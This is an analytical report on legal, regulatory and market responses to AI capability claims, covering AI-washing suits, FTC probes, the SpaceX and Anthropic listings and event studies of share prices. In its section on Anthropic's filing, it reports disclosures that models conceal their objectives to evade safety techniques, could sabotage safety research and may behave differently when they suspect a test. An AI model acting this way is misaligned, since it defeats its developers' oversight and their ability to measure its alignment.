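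Shah and colleagues also counted 16 suits in 2025, a record but only about 8% of all securities class actions that year. Of their 51 suits, 33 alleged AI washing, 18 alleged that a company had hidden risks or limitations of its AI, and six concerned AI that had failed in use. Some suits fell into more than one group.

Investors have had limited success in court. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of nine early rulings on motions to dismiss. In all nine, the judge threw out at least part of the case. This tally overstates the companies' success, because a suit that lost one minor claim counts the same as one that lost everything.

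Legal claims tend to survive when they concern present facts that someone could check. In the General Motors case, the judge let investors pursue the allegation that the company had misrepresented how much human oversight Cruise's driverless cars needed. Human involvement was also the central fact in the Presto and Nate cases, probably because it is easy to document. Workers appear on payrolls and in contractors' invoices, and they can testify. The suit against GitLab failed partly because the investors had no comparable evidence.

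Shah and colleagues found eight AI-related suits that had settled by the end of January 2026. The median settlement was about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for securities class actions in general. The average was about $33 million, but the self-driving truck company TuSimple's $189 million settlement made up 72% of the total. Without it, the average falls to about $11 million. Eight cases are too few to show that AI-related suits generally settle for less than others, and the strongest suits may still be in progress.

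### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers by enforcing a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it, so the FTC can win by showing that the company never did adequate tests.

This rule suits capability claims well. In 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising 98% accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, when independent testing had found it was only 53% accurate on general writing. Workado had to stop making such claims without evidence but paid no fine.

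The FTC's 2026 inquiry involves much larger companies. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which were first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). These are subpoenas that the FTC can issue before accusing a company of anything. A recipient can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw the demand, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce it.

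An unnamed source told Axios that the FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, privacy policies, and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter most for capability claims, because investigators could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with its incident reports from that time.

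On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its public offering to investors, the FTC also demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC had not accused either company of deceiving anyone, and a case of this kind would protect customers rather than shareholders.

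### Claims about models that outsiders haven't seen

None of the SEC and Justice Department cases above concerns a frontier developer, let alone its description of an unreleased or future model. The closest precedents come from other industries.

Nikola, a maker of electric and hydrogen trucks, had not yet produced anything for sale when its founder, Trevor Milton, misled investors into thinking it had reached important technical milestones. One video seemed to show a prototype driving under its own power when it was rolling downhill. Nikola settled with the SEC for $125 million in 2021. An AI developer could be liable in the same way for inventing a test result for an unreleased model, because the result is a claim about something that has supposedly happened.

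A class action that investors filed against Apple in 2025 comes closer to addressing a claim about a future system. They allege that Apple advertised AI features without a working prototype or any reasonable basis for believing it could deliver them. Their case focuses on what Apple had when it made the forecast rather than on whether the forecast was too optimistic.

A dispute over a frontier model would probably be harder to resolve than either of these. Suppose a developer announces that its unreleased model "found a serious flaw in 89% of the programs we tested". The model succeeds on 20% of single attempts, but the developer gave it ten attempts at each program. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The statement is literally true. Investors who sued for fraud would have to persuade a court that a reasonable reader would have assumed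 one attempt, that the difference was material, and that executives knew the announcement was misleading or were reckless about it. They would also have to prove that the misleading figure caused their losses.

They would also need the version of the model that the claim described. Developers keep training a model until its release, and sometimes afterwards, so a poor result in June doesn't prove that a claim made in April was false. The best evidence would be a saved copy of the April model, the software used to test it, and the logs. The SEC and the FTC can demand this evidence before they sue, but private investors usually can't, so the agencies are much better placed to bring the first case.

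Proving what executives knew would be harder at a frontier developer than it was at Nate, where, according to the SEC, the chief executive was told in a message that the automation rate was close to zero. A frontier developer may have thousands of conflicting test results, and its researchers may honestly disagree about what they mean. If the claim was about a system that doesn't exist yet, investors would need evidence such as an internal forecast that contradicted the public one.

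### Do the penalties deter anyone?

Lawyers who think existing law is adequate can point out that it has covered every lie about AI so far. Quinn Emanuel argues that the SEC is applying familiar theories to a new class of companies, as it did with the blood-testing company Theranos and with Nikola. SEC staff similarly said in 2024 that existing disclosure rules could apply to AI and that they would look for a reasonable basis for claims about its prospects, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

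The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. He said that "enforcement will be present" where companies failed to disclose material information accurately. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) linked his remarks to investors' worries about an AI bubble and circular deals. Woodcock's reported comments did not identify any company under examination.

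The argument that the law deters too little rests mostly on how rarely and lightly the authorities punish. SEC enforcement actions of all kinds fell 40%, from 583 in the 2024 financial year to 348 in 2026, while civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion to $343 million. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) warns companies not to infer that their risk has fallen, because the SEC's leaders want more cases about fraud and harm to investors. WilmerHale sells advice to companies that fear an investigation, but it is right that the totals don't show what happened to AI cases. The amount returned to harmed investors nearly tripled in 2026, to $731 million.

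A fine deters fraud only if it is large enough to outweigh the gain, given the chance of getting caught. Suppose a founder makes $3 million from a false claim, and the SEC will make her return it and pay another $3 million as a penalty if it catches her. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, her expected loss is $600,000, so the lie is still very profitable. It stops being profitable only when the chance reaches one in two. Prison is a further deterrent, but an uncertain one. Prosecutors charged Milton over the same conduct as the SEC did, and he received a presidential pardon in March 2025.

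Heavier penalties would help, but the difficulty of detecting false claims is probably the bigger weakness. It took a journalist to expose Nate, even though any employee in the call centre could have understood the truth. An exaggerated claim about an unreleased model might be apparent only to the few dozen people who can read its test logs, so the authorities would depend heavily on one of them coming forward.

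The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the money it collects. In the 2026 financial year it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, an average of about $2.4 million each. It makes awards only in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million, so someone who had reported Delphia or Presto would have received nothing. A successful case against a frontier developer would almost certainly pass that threshold, but the people who could report the developer often own shares in it, and reporting it might reduce the value of those shares by far more than $2.4 million.

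## What SpaceX and Anthropic told investors before listing

Prosecutors and regulators usually act after investors have lost money. A stock market listing is one of the few occasions when a government agency questions a company's claims before the public can buy its shares. SpaceX and Anthropic both went through this process in 2026. It led them to publish a lot of cautious language, but it didn't test whether either company's technology worked.

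### From confidential draft to first trade

A company usually begins by sending the SEC a confidential draft of its Form S-1, the registration statement that contains the prospectus. SEC staff reply with written comments, and the company answers them and revises the draft, often several times. The company must publish the registration statement at least 15 days before the roadshow, in which managers and bankers pitch the shares to investors. Nobody can buy the shares until the SEC declares the registration statement effective. The company must then file annual, quarterly and event reports like any other listed company.

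SpaceX sent the SEC *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1* (2026) on 30 March and *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2* (2026) on 7 May. It was still revising the public version in June, when it filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) nine days before trading began. SpaceX's first trade came 74 days after its first draft, compared with 171 days for Anthropic.

| Step | SpaceX | Anthropic |
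|---|---|---|
| First confidential draft | 30 March | 1 June |
| First comments from SEC staff | 24 April | Not yet public |
| Public filing | 20 May | 26 October |
| Roadshow | Early June | From 10 November |
| First day of trading | 12 June | 19 November |
| Release of the SEC's comment letters | 13 July | Mid-December at the earliest |

Securities law limits publicity during this period so that people buy shares based on the prospectus rather than advertising. Before the public filing, a company can announce little more than its intention to sell shares. Anthropic's notice of 1 June was only a few sentences long and gave no price. After the public filing, a company can send investors other written sales material but generally has to file it with the SEC. Factual product news for customers is exempt, so a developer can launch a new model during its offering.

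Most managers avoid interviews in these weeks, according to The Information, but SpaceX's website for the offering linked to one. The rapper Nicki Minaj also made a surprise appearance in a video of a rocket launch two days after the public filing. On 4 June the company posted what SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) called a "hype video" and attached it to that document as an exhibit. The video was therefore on the public record but not in the registration statement, where the strict liability of Section 11 would have applied.

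The covers of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) both stated that the SEC had neither approved the shares nor, in Anthropic's wording, "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that telling anyone otherwise is a crime. In the SEC's review, which investors could easily mistake for approval, staff check whether a company has addressed the required subjects clearly enough, but they don't rerun its benchmarks.

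### Data centres in space

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Musk called building AI data centres in space "a no-brainer" and said space would be the cheapest place for AI within two to three years. In February, after announcing the merger of SpaceX and xAI, he said space-based AI was "obviously the only way to scale".

SpaceX was much more guarded in its draft filing. It wrote that its plans for computing in orbit were in their "early stages", relied on "unproven technologies" and might never be commercially viable, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The harsh environment could cause equipment in orbit to malfunction or fail. The company's growth also depended on Starship, a rocket that had already suffered delays and failed tests.

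Reuters reported this warning on 21 April, three days before SEC staff sent their first comments, so the staff had not demanded it. SpaceX had also already warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's technology (Reuters, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*, 2026). The company's lawyers had good reason to include such warnings without being asked, because a risk disclosed in the prospectus is harder to sue over.

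Musk's remarks and the warning don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can truthfully write that orbital data centres "may not" be profitable whether they are 95% sure of success or only 5% sure. Investors could have guessed that failure was possible, but the warning didn't include how likely the company thought it was.

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, after a lower initial rate, for computing capacity at a data centre in Memphis until May 2029. The space-news site SpaceWar argued that SpaceX would not be negotiating such long leases if it really expected orbital data centres to outcompete those on the ground within two to three years. This seems too strong, because either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, and the owner of a working data centre has every reason to rent it out, whatever it plans to build next. But the contract does show that customers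 in 2026 were paying for data centres on the ground.

The cautious passages appeared alongside some very bold claims. SpaceX estimated its potential AI market at $26.5 trillion, 93% of its total potential market, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year. The roadshow included a nearly 18-minute video promoting orbital data centres, a lunar economy and asteroid mining, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Forces Investors to Bet on Musk's Entangled AI Empire* (2026) reported. At an investor event, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks selling the shares, called Musk "the Edison of our time".

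SpaceX may have shown investors more than it showed the public before listing. *SpaceX showed investors an AI device before IPO; Musk denies it* (Riley, 2026) covers a report that the company privately showed them an AI device, which Musk denies. Without a public record of such meetings, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

### What the SEC's staff asked SpaceX

The SEC released its correspondence with SpaceX a month after investors had paid $75 billion for the shares. The staff's first letter contained 56 comments, according to *Post-mortem* (McKenna and Usvyatsky, 2026). The accounting firm Deloitte examined a sample of 50 recent listings and found an average of 22 comments and a maximum of 45. Other complicated companies have received a similar number to SpaceX or more, including Coinbase with 55 and Alibaba with 86. The review took four rounds, which is normal.

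The staff repeatedly asked SpaceX why it didn't present monthly active users and other performance measures. McKenna and Usvyatsky also list comments on risk factors, shareholders' rights, tax, revenue recognition and the useful life of equipment. They discuss whether SpaceX should have given more detail about its AI business.

Some of these subjects, such as how long chips last, matter a great deal to an AI company. Suppose a developer buys $30 billion of chips and assumes they will last six years. It records a cost of $5 billion a year, but if the chips are obsolete after three years, the true cost is $10 billion a year. An accountant can question the six-year assumption without knowing how good the company's models are.

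Nothing on the list concerns whether data centres would work in orbit or how xAI's models compared with competitors' models. The comments on risk factors could have touched on such questions, but the staff could not test the answers. Some comments led to no change in the prospectus, so investors could not have known at the time that the staff had raised those subjects.

### Objections to the SpaceX listing

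Outside critics focused on price, accounting and control. AFT (2026), an American teachers' union, wrote to the SEC on 6 May that SpaceX would list at about 95 times its yearly sales, based on reported 2025 revenue of $18.5 billion. Twitter listed at 12.4 times sales in 2013, a multiple that would have valued SpaceX at about $230 billion instead of the $1.75 trillion it was seeking. At any ordinary multiple, most of SpaceX's price depended on its future performance, though Twitter may be a poor comparison for a rocket company.

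The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to SpaceX's unequal voting rights in a letter to the company on 9 June. CII (2026) cited voting control of 85.1%, rising to 88.4%, and urged SpaceX to sell a single class of shares with equal votes. The prospectus confirmed that Musk would be able to decide most matters put to shareholders. This makes it harder for shareholders to hold him accountable for his forecasts, because they can't replace him if the forecasts keep turning out wrong.

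Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's listing. Warren (2026) argued that the size of the offering alone would justify a careful review, and raised concerns about the company's valuation and accounting. On 10 June, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published her request, which included a call to investigate the index funds and other financial firms involved. SpaceX's shares began trading two days later.

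The objection that most nearly concerned a capability claim came four days after the listing. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owned no SpaceX shares, complained to the SEC that SpaceX had omitted information about xAI. The SpaceX deal had valued xAI at $250 billion. Most of xAI's co-founders then left between February and late March, and Musk posted that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported SOC's allegation that the amended S-1 mentioned neither the departures nor Musk's statement.

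SpaceX had disclosed "changes in personnel" and "organizational restructurings" in its AI work. That was true, but few readers would have guessed from it that most of the founders had left. Musk's post was public, though, so a court might decide that it was already part of the total mix of information. SOC also thought SpaceX should have discussed whether xAI's assets had lost value, which was a fair question about a $250 billion business whose owner had just said it needed rebuilding.

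### What Anthropic wrote in its filing

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. Risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Although Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies new listings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common, some of the risks Anthropic listed were unusual.

In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied how a lawyer might word such a risk, with a disclosure that gave no guarantee that the company's products would not cause the collapse of civilisation. In a fairly similar but less blunt disclosure, Anthropic told investors that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential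 risks to humanity" without proper safeguards.

Anthropic wrote that its best models had already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons, and that it expected future models to show them too. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also quotes the company's admission that its safeguards were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

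Anthropic also reported that its models were doing a growing share of its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model (one that doesn't behave as its makers intend) could therefore damage the research meant to detect it, or add flaws to the next model's training. The company added that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (filing quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

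This warning may be the most useful sentence in the document for judging Anthropic's later statements. If the company announces next year that a model is its best aligned yet, investors will already know that Anthropic expected such measurements to become less reliable. The warning is consistent with UK AISI's finding that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in a test.

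Anthropic was also optimistic in the filing, writing that it believed AI would rapidly transform every sector of the economy, with a greater effect than electricity or the internet. The statutory safe harbour didn't cover this forecast.

### How the filing compares with Anthropic's public statements

Lockwood quotes Amodei's prediction, from a January 2026 essay, that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the essay's remedies more valuable than its warnings. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were producing most of the code at major AI companies. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but that companies had to slow down.

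| Subject | Amodei in public | Anthropic in the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | People have raised concerns about "existential risks" |
| Disease | Cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | Cures for major diseases "within reach" |
| AI building AI | Perhaps one or two years until AI builds its successor by itself | Models "increasingly perform our research" |
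| Programming | Models write most of the code at major AI companies | Models write "a large and growing share" of Anthropic's code |

The prospectus is compatible with what Amodei said elsewhere, but he was more specific in every case, about both benefits and dangers. This is to be expected, because Section 11 of the Securities Act gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove any number or date that might turn out wrong. An investor who read only the prospectus therefore saw the statements for which Anthropic was most accountable, but those statements were also the hardest to prove false.

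The S-1 also lacked results for the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth had slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, disagreed with critics who thought the company was hiding them. He argued that 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts to the required standard, and he expected the figures in the next amendment. Revenue still grew by 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. He blamed the slowdown partly on customers' dislike of several Claude models and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Sales figures are only a rough measure of how good a model is, but a developer can't improve them by choosing a different harness.

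### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. The filing says that "concerns have been raised", while Anthropic's chief executive has put the risk at 10% to 25%, and that gap supports Mowshowitz's complaint.

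On the other hand, few companies have told investors that their staff worry about the end of humanity, and Nolan called the disclosures perhaps the wildest in any such filing. Amodei's figure is also a personal guess, and Anthropic would have struggled to show a court a reasonable basis for it or any other number.

Even a 25% chance of human extinction gives investors little reason to buy bonds instead of Anthropic shares, because extinction would wipe out every other investment too. A smaller disaster that ruined Anthropic but spared the rest of the economy matters much more to a shareholder. Anthropic addressed this risk by warning that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. For valuing the shares, that warning was probably more useful than the one about extinction.

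### Warnings that bind nobody

Another complaint is that describing a danger in a risk factor doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything about it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He also found that its core business plan was "closing the loop", or using its models to build better ones, and that it expected to lose to its competitors if it failed to do so. Amodei was publicly asking for limits on the same process.

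Critics had made similar complaints about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic is supposed to match its safeguards to its models' abilities. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that people remembered the policy as a promise to pause when safety fell behind, although it only implied this. From the start, Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them, and it softened the policy in steps as its valuation rose. After a revision in October 2024, the rating group SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. *What could be more topical on the EAF* similarly accuses Anthropic of dropping commitments to plan for pauses without openly admitting it.

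Anthropic can point to its status as a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. An independent trust generally chooses a majority of the board, while the seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors who took the warnings seriously and wanted the company to slow down would have little power to make it do so.

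The warnings did not put many buyers off. When Anthropic opened its roadshow on 10 November, it planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Companies can still enlarge an offering at that stage, as SpaceX's *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026) had explained. On 18 November, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a third more than the original offering would have raised at the middle of its price range.

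### The delayed model

Eleven days after the shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) made clear that the delay was to training. The company hoped to start pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, in January. The headline *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) was somewhat misleading, because investors who read "release" could have thought that a finished model was being held back until then.

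Amodei (2026) made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on his personal website that also proposed legislation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraph. Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, and said it might extend the delay if progress by January was too slow.

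Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone, but here it did, at least for six weeks. Outsiders should take a costly action like this more seriously than a warning. The delay also confirms the other criticism in a way, because Anthropic chose it and could have ended it at any time.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" on the six-week delay and that pretraining had been due to start in November. He gave no exact date in that paragraph. If Anthropic made the decision before pricing its shares on 18 November, investors could ask whether the prospectus should have mentioned it. Six weeks could be material even to a company of Anthropic's size. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

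Investors would find it hard to sue over that question because the share price rose. The news was public by 9:07 a.m. in New York, judging by the timestamp on *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The market opened at 9:30 with the shares about 7% higher. Buyers may have welcomed the caution or taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. They may also have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours from that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption.

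A company can lawfully publish important news on its chief executive's website. Since 2013, the SEC has accepted even social media for this purpose, if the company has told investors where to look. Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company should be due by the end of March 2027 and must include updated risk factors. Readers can then check whether the company still describes its ability to measure alignment in the same way.

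### OpenAI's unpublished draft

The public can't make any of these comparisons for OpenAI. The company announced on 8 June that it had submitted a draft registration statement (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but it appears not to have filed publicly since. Altman decided in September not to list in 2026, which left OpenAI under no pressure to do so. It can revise the draft or abandon the listing without showing the public what it wrote about its models.

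If OpenAI's listing does go ahead, outsiders should eventually see its earlier drafts too. SpaceX's confidential drafts are now on the SEC's public database. Before the SEC released its letters, McKenna and Usvyatsky worked out several of the staff's concerns by comparing the first draft with the published S-1. The same method would show which claims OpenAI weakened between its first draft and the version it used to sell shares.

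## How share and bond prices react to capability claims

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher after it announced a delay in training its next model, but we can't tell from the rise alone how much of it the delay caused. Economists try to isolate the effect of one piece of news with an event study. According to MacKinlay (1997), the method assumes that prices in a rational market reflect news immediately. If so, the change in a company's share price around an announcement measures how much the announcement changed the company's value.

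### How an event study works

A researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the market, often from about 100 trading days that end a few weeks before the event. Beta is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%, and alpha is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is what remains:

abnormal return = share's return − (alpha + beta × market's return)

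Suppose a software company's shares have an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1.5. On the day an AI developer announces a model that does similar work, the market falls 2% and the shares fall 9%. The market's fall would normally take the shares down 3%, so the abnormal return is −6%. If the shares' unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2%, the abnormal return is three standard deviations below zero. Under a normal distribution, chance would produce an abnormal return that low about once in 740 trading days, although large moves are more common in real share prices.

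Researchers often add up the abnormal returns of several days, because news can leak early and investors may take time to understand it. But a longer window adds noise. Over nine days, the standard deviation of the total is 6% (2% × √9), so the same 6% fall would be unremarkable.

The textbook chapter *Event Studies* warns that an abnormal return only describes how a price moved relative to a statistical benchmark. Treating it as the effect of the event requires further assumptions, such as that no other news moved the price. If the software company had also reported poor sales that morning, the calculation would still give a single figure of −6% for both pieces of news.

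An event study also can't show whether the claim was true. A 6% fall is reasonable if investors see a one-in-ten chance that the new model will destroy 60% of the company's value. Those who sold may have acted sensibly even if the model later turns out to be useless.

### DeepSeek and the price of training a model

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights that anyone could download and run. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares closed 17.0% below Friday's price. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, also records falls of 9.1% in an index of chip companies and 1.5% in the S&P 500. If Nvidia's beta were 2, subtracting twice the S&P 500's fall would leave an abnormal return of −14%. That would understate the reaction, because Nvidia is part of the index. If it made up 6% of the S&P 500, its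 own fall would account for about one percentage point of the index's 1.5% fall.

Outsiders could already test R1 by running it themselves, and they could see that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. R1's published scores were roughly level with those of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science.

DeepSeek's claim about its costs, which outsiders could not check, alarmed investors. The company said training the base model underneath R1 had cost $5.576 million, while outside estimates for GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 were about $79 million and $170 million. If a model this good cost so little to train, AI companies might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips. But the figure left out DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, so it was not the full cost of developing such a model from scratch. DeepSeek had also published it in December, a month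 before the crash. Taboga notes that prices moved only after outside analyses and data on R1's popularity had circulated, which fits poorly with the assumption that prices reflect news immediately.

A peer-reviewed account later put the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, at about $294,000. Other analysts questioned DeepSeek's cost figures. More importantly, investors had drawn the wrong conclusion about chips, so DeepSeek's claim could have been entirely true and still a bad reason to sell Nvidia. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases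 total consumption of it.

Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day and had regained most of the loss by 20 February, but soon fell again. The recovery came long before anyone had the revenue figures that would have justified it.

Taboga compares this episode with the release of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, on 16 July 2026:

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
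|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Chip company index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | Not listed | −35.1% |

Kimi K3 was also close to the best models available, but Moonshot charged similar prices to theirs and made no comparable claim about cheap training. Shares in Chinese developers that sold similar models and had few other businesses fell the most. In Taboga's interpretation, investors treated R1 as news about how many chips AI needs and Kimi K3 as news about competition. That is plausible, but these are raw price changes rather than abnormal returns. Both releases came during an earnings season, and Kimi K3's release in July also coincided with renewed fighting between the US and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares.

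### Software shares in early 2026

In early 2026 investors began selling shares in companies whose products or services Anthropic's products might replace. Shares in legal publishers and other software companies fell in early February, after Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Claude to particular office jobs. Later that month the selling spread to companies that maintain old computer systems, because Anthropic was promoting Claude as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, a decades-old language that many banks still depend on.

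*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applied an event study to 31 companies. Eight that sold maintenance or modernisation of old systems, including IBM and Accenture, had an average abnormal return of −6.39% over the three trading days centred on 24 February. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems averaged −2.61%, even though cheaper modernisation ought to help them.

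These results depend heavily on the choice of days. Over 24 and 25 February, the suppliers' average was only −0.92%, and the financial companies gained 0.26%. Most of the fall therefore came on 23 February, when CNBC covered the story. The study also measured abnormal returns against seven software and infrastructure companies, including Salesforce and Adobe, instead of the whole market. If investors were also selling some of those shares for fear of AI, the benchmark would have hidden part of the effect. The study presents its evidence as exploratory, which is fair given that it covers only 31 companies and a few dates.

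According to the study, the announcements did not prove that Claude was widely used for this work. On 5 March, Anthropic published research that distinguished the tasks AI could do in theory from those people were using it for. The suppliers' average abnormal return around that date was close to zero, while the financial companies' was −3.06%.

The clearest evidence that an announcement caused selling concerns Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for flaws. Anthropic announced it at 1 p.m. New York time on Friday 20 February, and cybersecurity shares began falling within minutes, according to Webull. *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (B2B News, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10% on Monday. CrowdStrike's loss reached almost 17% over four days. But one cybersecurity fund was already in its seventh straight week of losses, which means much of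 the decline had begun before the tool launched.

Few of the sellers could have tried the tool, because Anthropic had released it only as a limited research preview. They also had to guess how far it competed with the companies whose shares they were selling. CrowdStrike mainly detects intruders on its customers' computers, whereas the tool looks for flaws in code. On 30 April, as Anthropic opened a successor product to its business customers, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it was building Claude Opus 4.7 into its software. Anthropic could therefore be a supplier to CrowdStrike as well as a competitor, though the press release doesn't prove that CrowdStrike will keep its profits.

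The price falls had reversed for the sector as a whole by early June, when a large fund of software shares was up 1.9% for the year, according to GMT8 Press (2026). A fund containing only cybersecurity shares was up 27%. Since the broader fund also holds cybersecurity companies, the rest of the software industry had probably done worse than 1.9%.

### Cybersecurity shares and Claude Mythos

Investors first learned of Claude Mythos from a leak. Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 draft documents in a publicly searchable store, and on 27 March 2026 Fortune reported that they described a powerful new model with serious security risks. Most investors had only press coverage of these unpublished drafts to go on. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5% that day, and Okta and Zscaler fell 6%, according to Stocktwits' *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*. Nath (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity stocks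 fall up to 6%* that a fund of cybersecurity shares lost 4.5%.

On 7 April Anthropic officially announced the model, along with Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to it for defensive work. This time CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks shares rose sharply, and Stocktwits' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Stocks Surge* reported CrowdStrike's best day in more than six months. Investors had known since March that the model was supposed to be dangerous in the hands of hackers, and now they learned that these two companies would be among the first to use it. JPMorgan had named Palo Alto Networks its top pick in the industry, which may explain part of that company's rise.

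Outsiders still had little independent evidence about the model. The partners who praised it benefited from the association, and CrowdStrike's chief technology officer supplied a statement for Anthropic's own announcement. The optimism soon faded, and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* described another fall in the industry's shares despite its part in the project.

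Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks then each rose more than 70% between April and the end of May, and *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector* credited the new model. But Bloomberg Law's *AI Fuels $280 Billion Cybersecurity Rally as Earnings Test Looms* (2026) put their gains in May alone at 64% and 57%. Most of the rise therefore came at least three weeks after the announcement, too late for an event study to attribute it to Mythos with any confidence. By then, investors were enthusiastic about almost any company they thought would benefit from AI.

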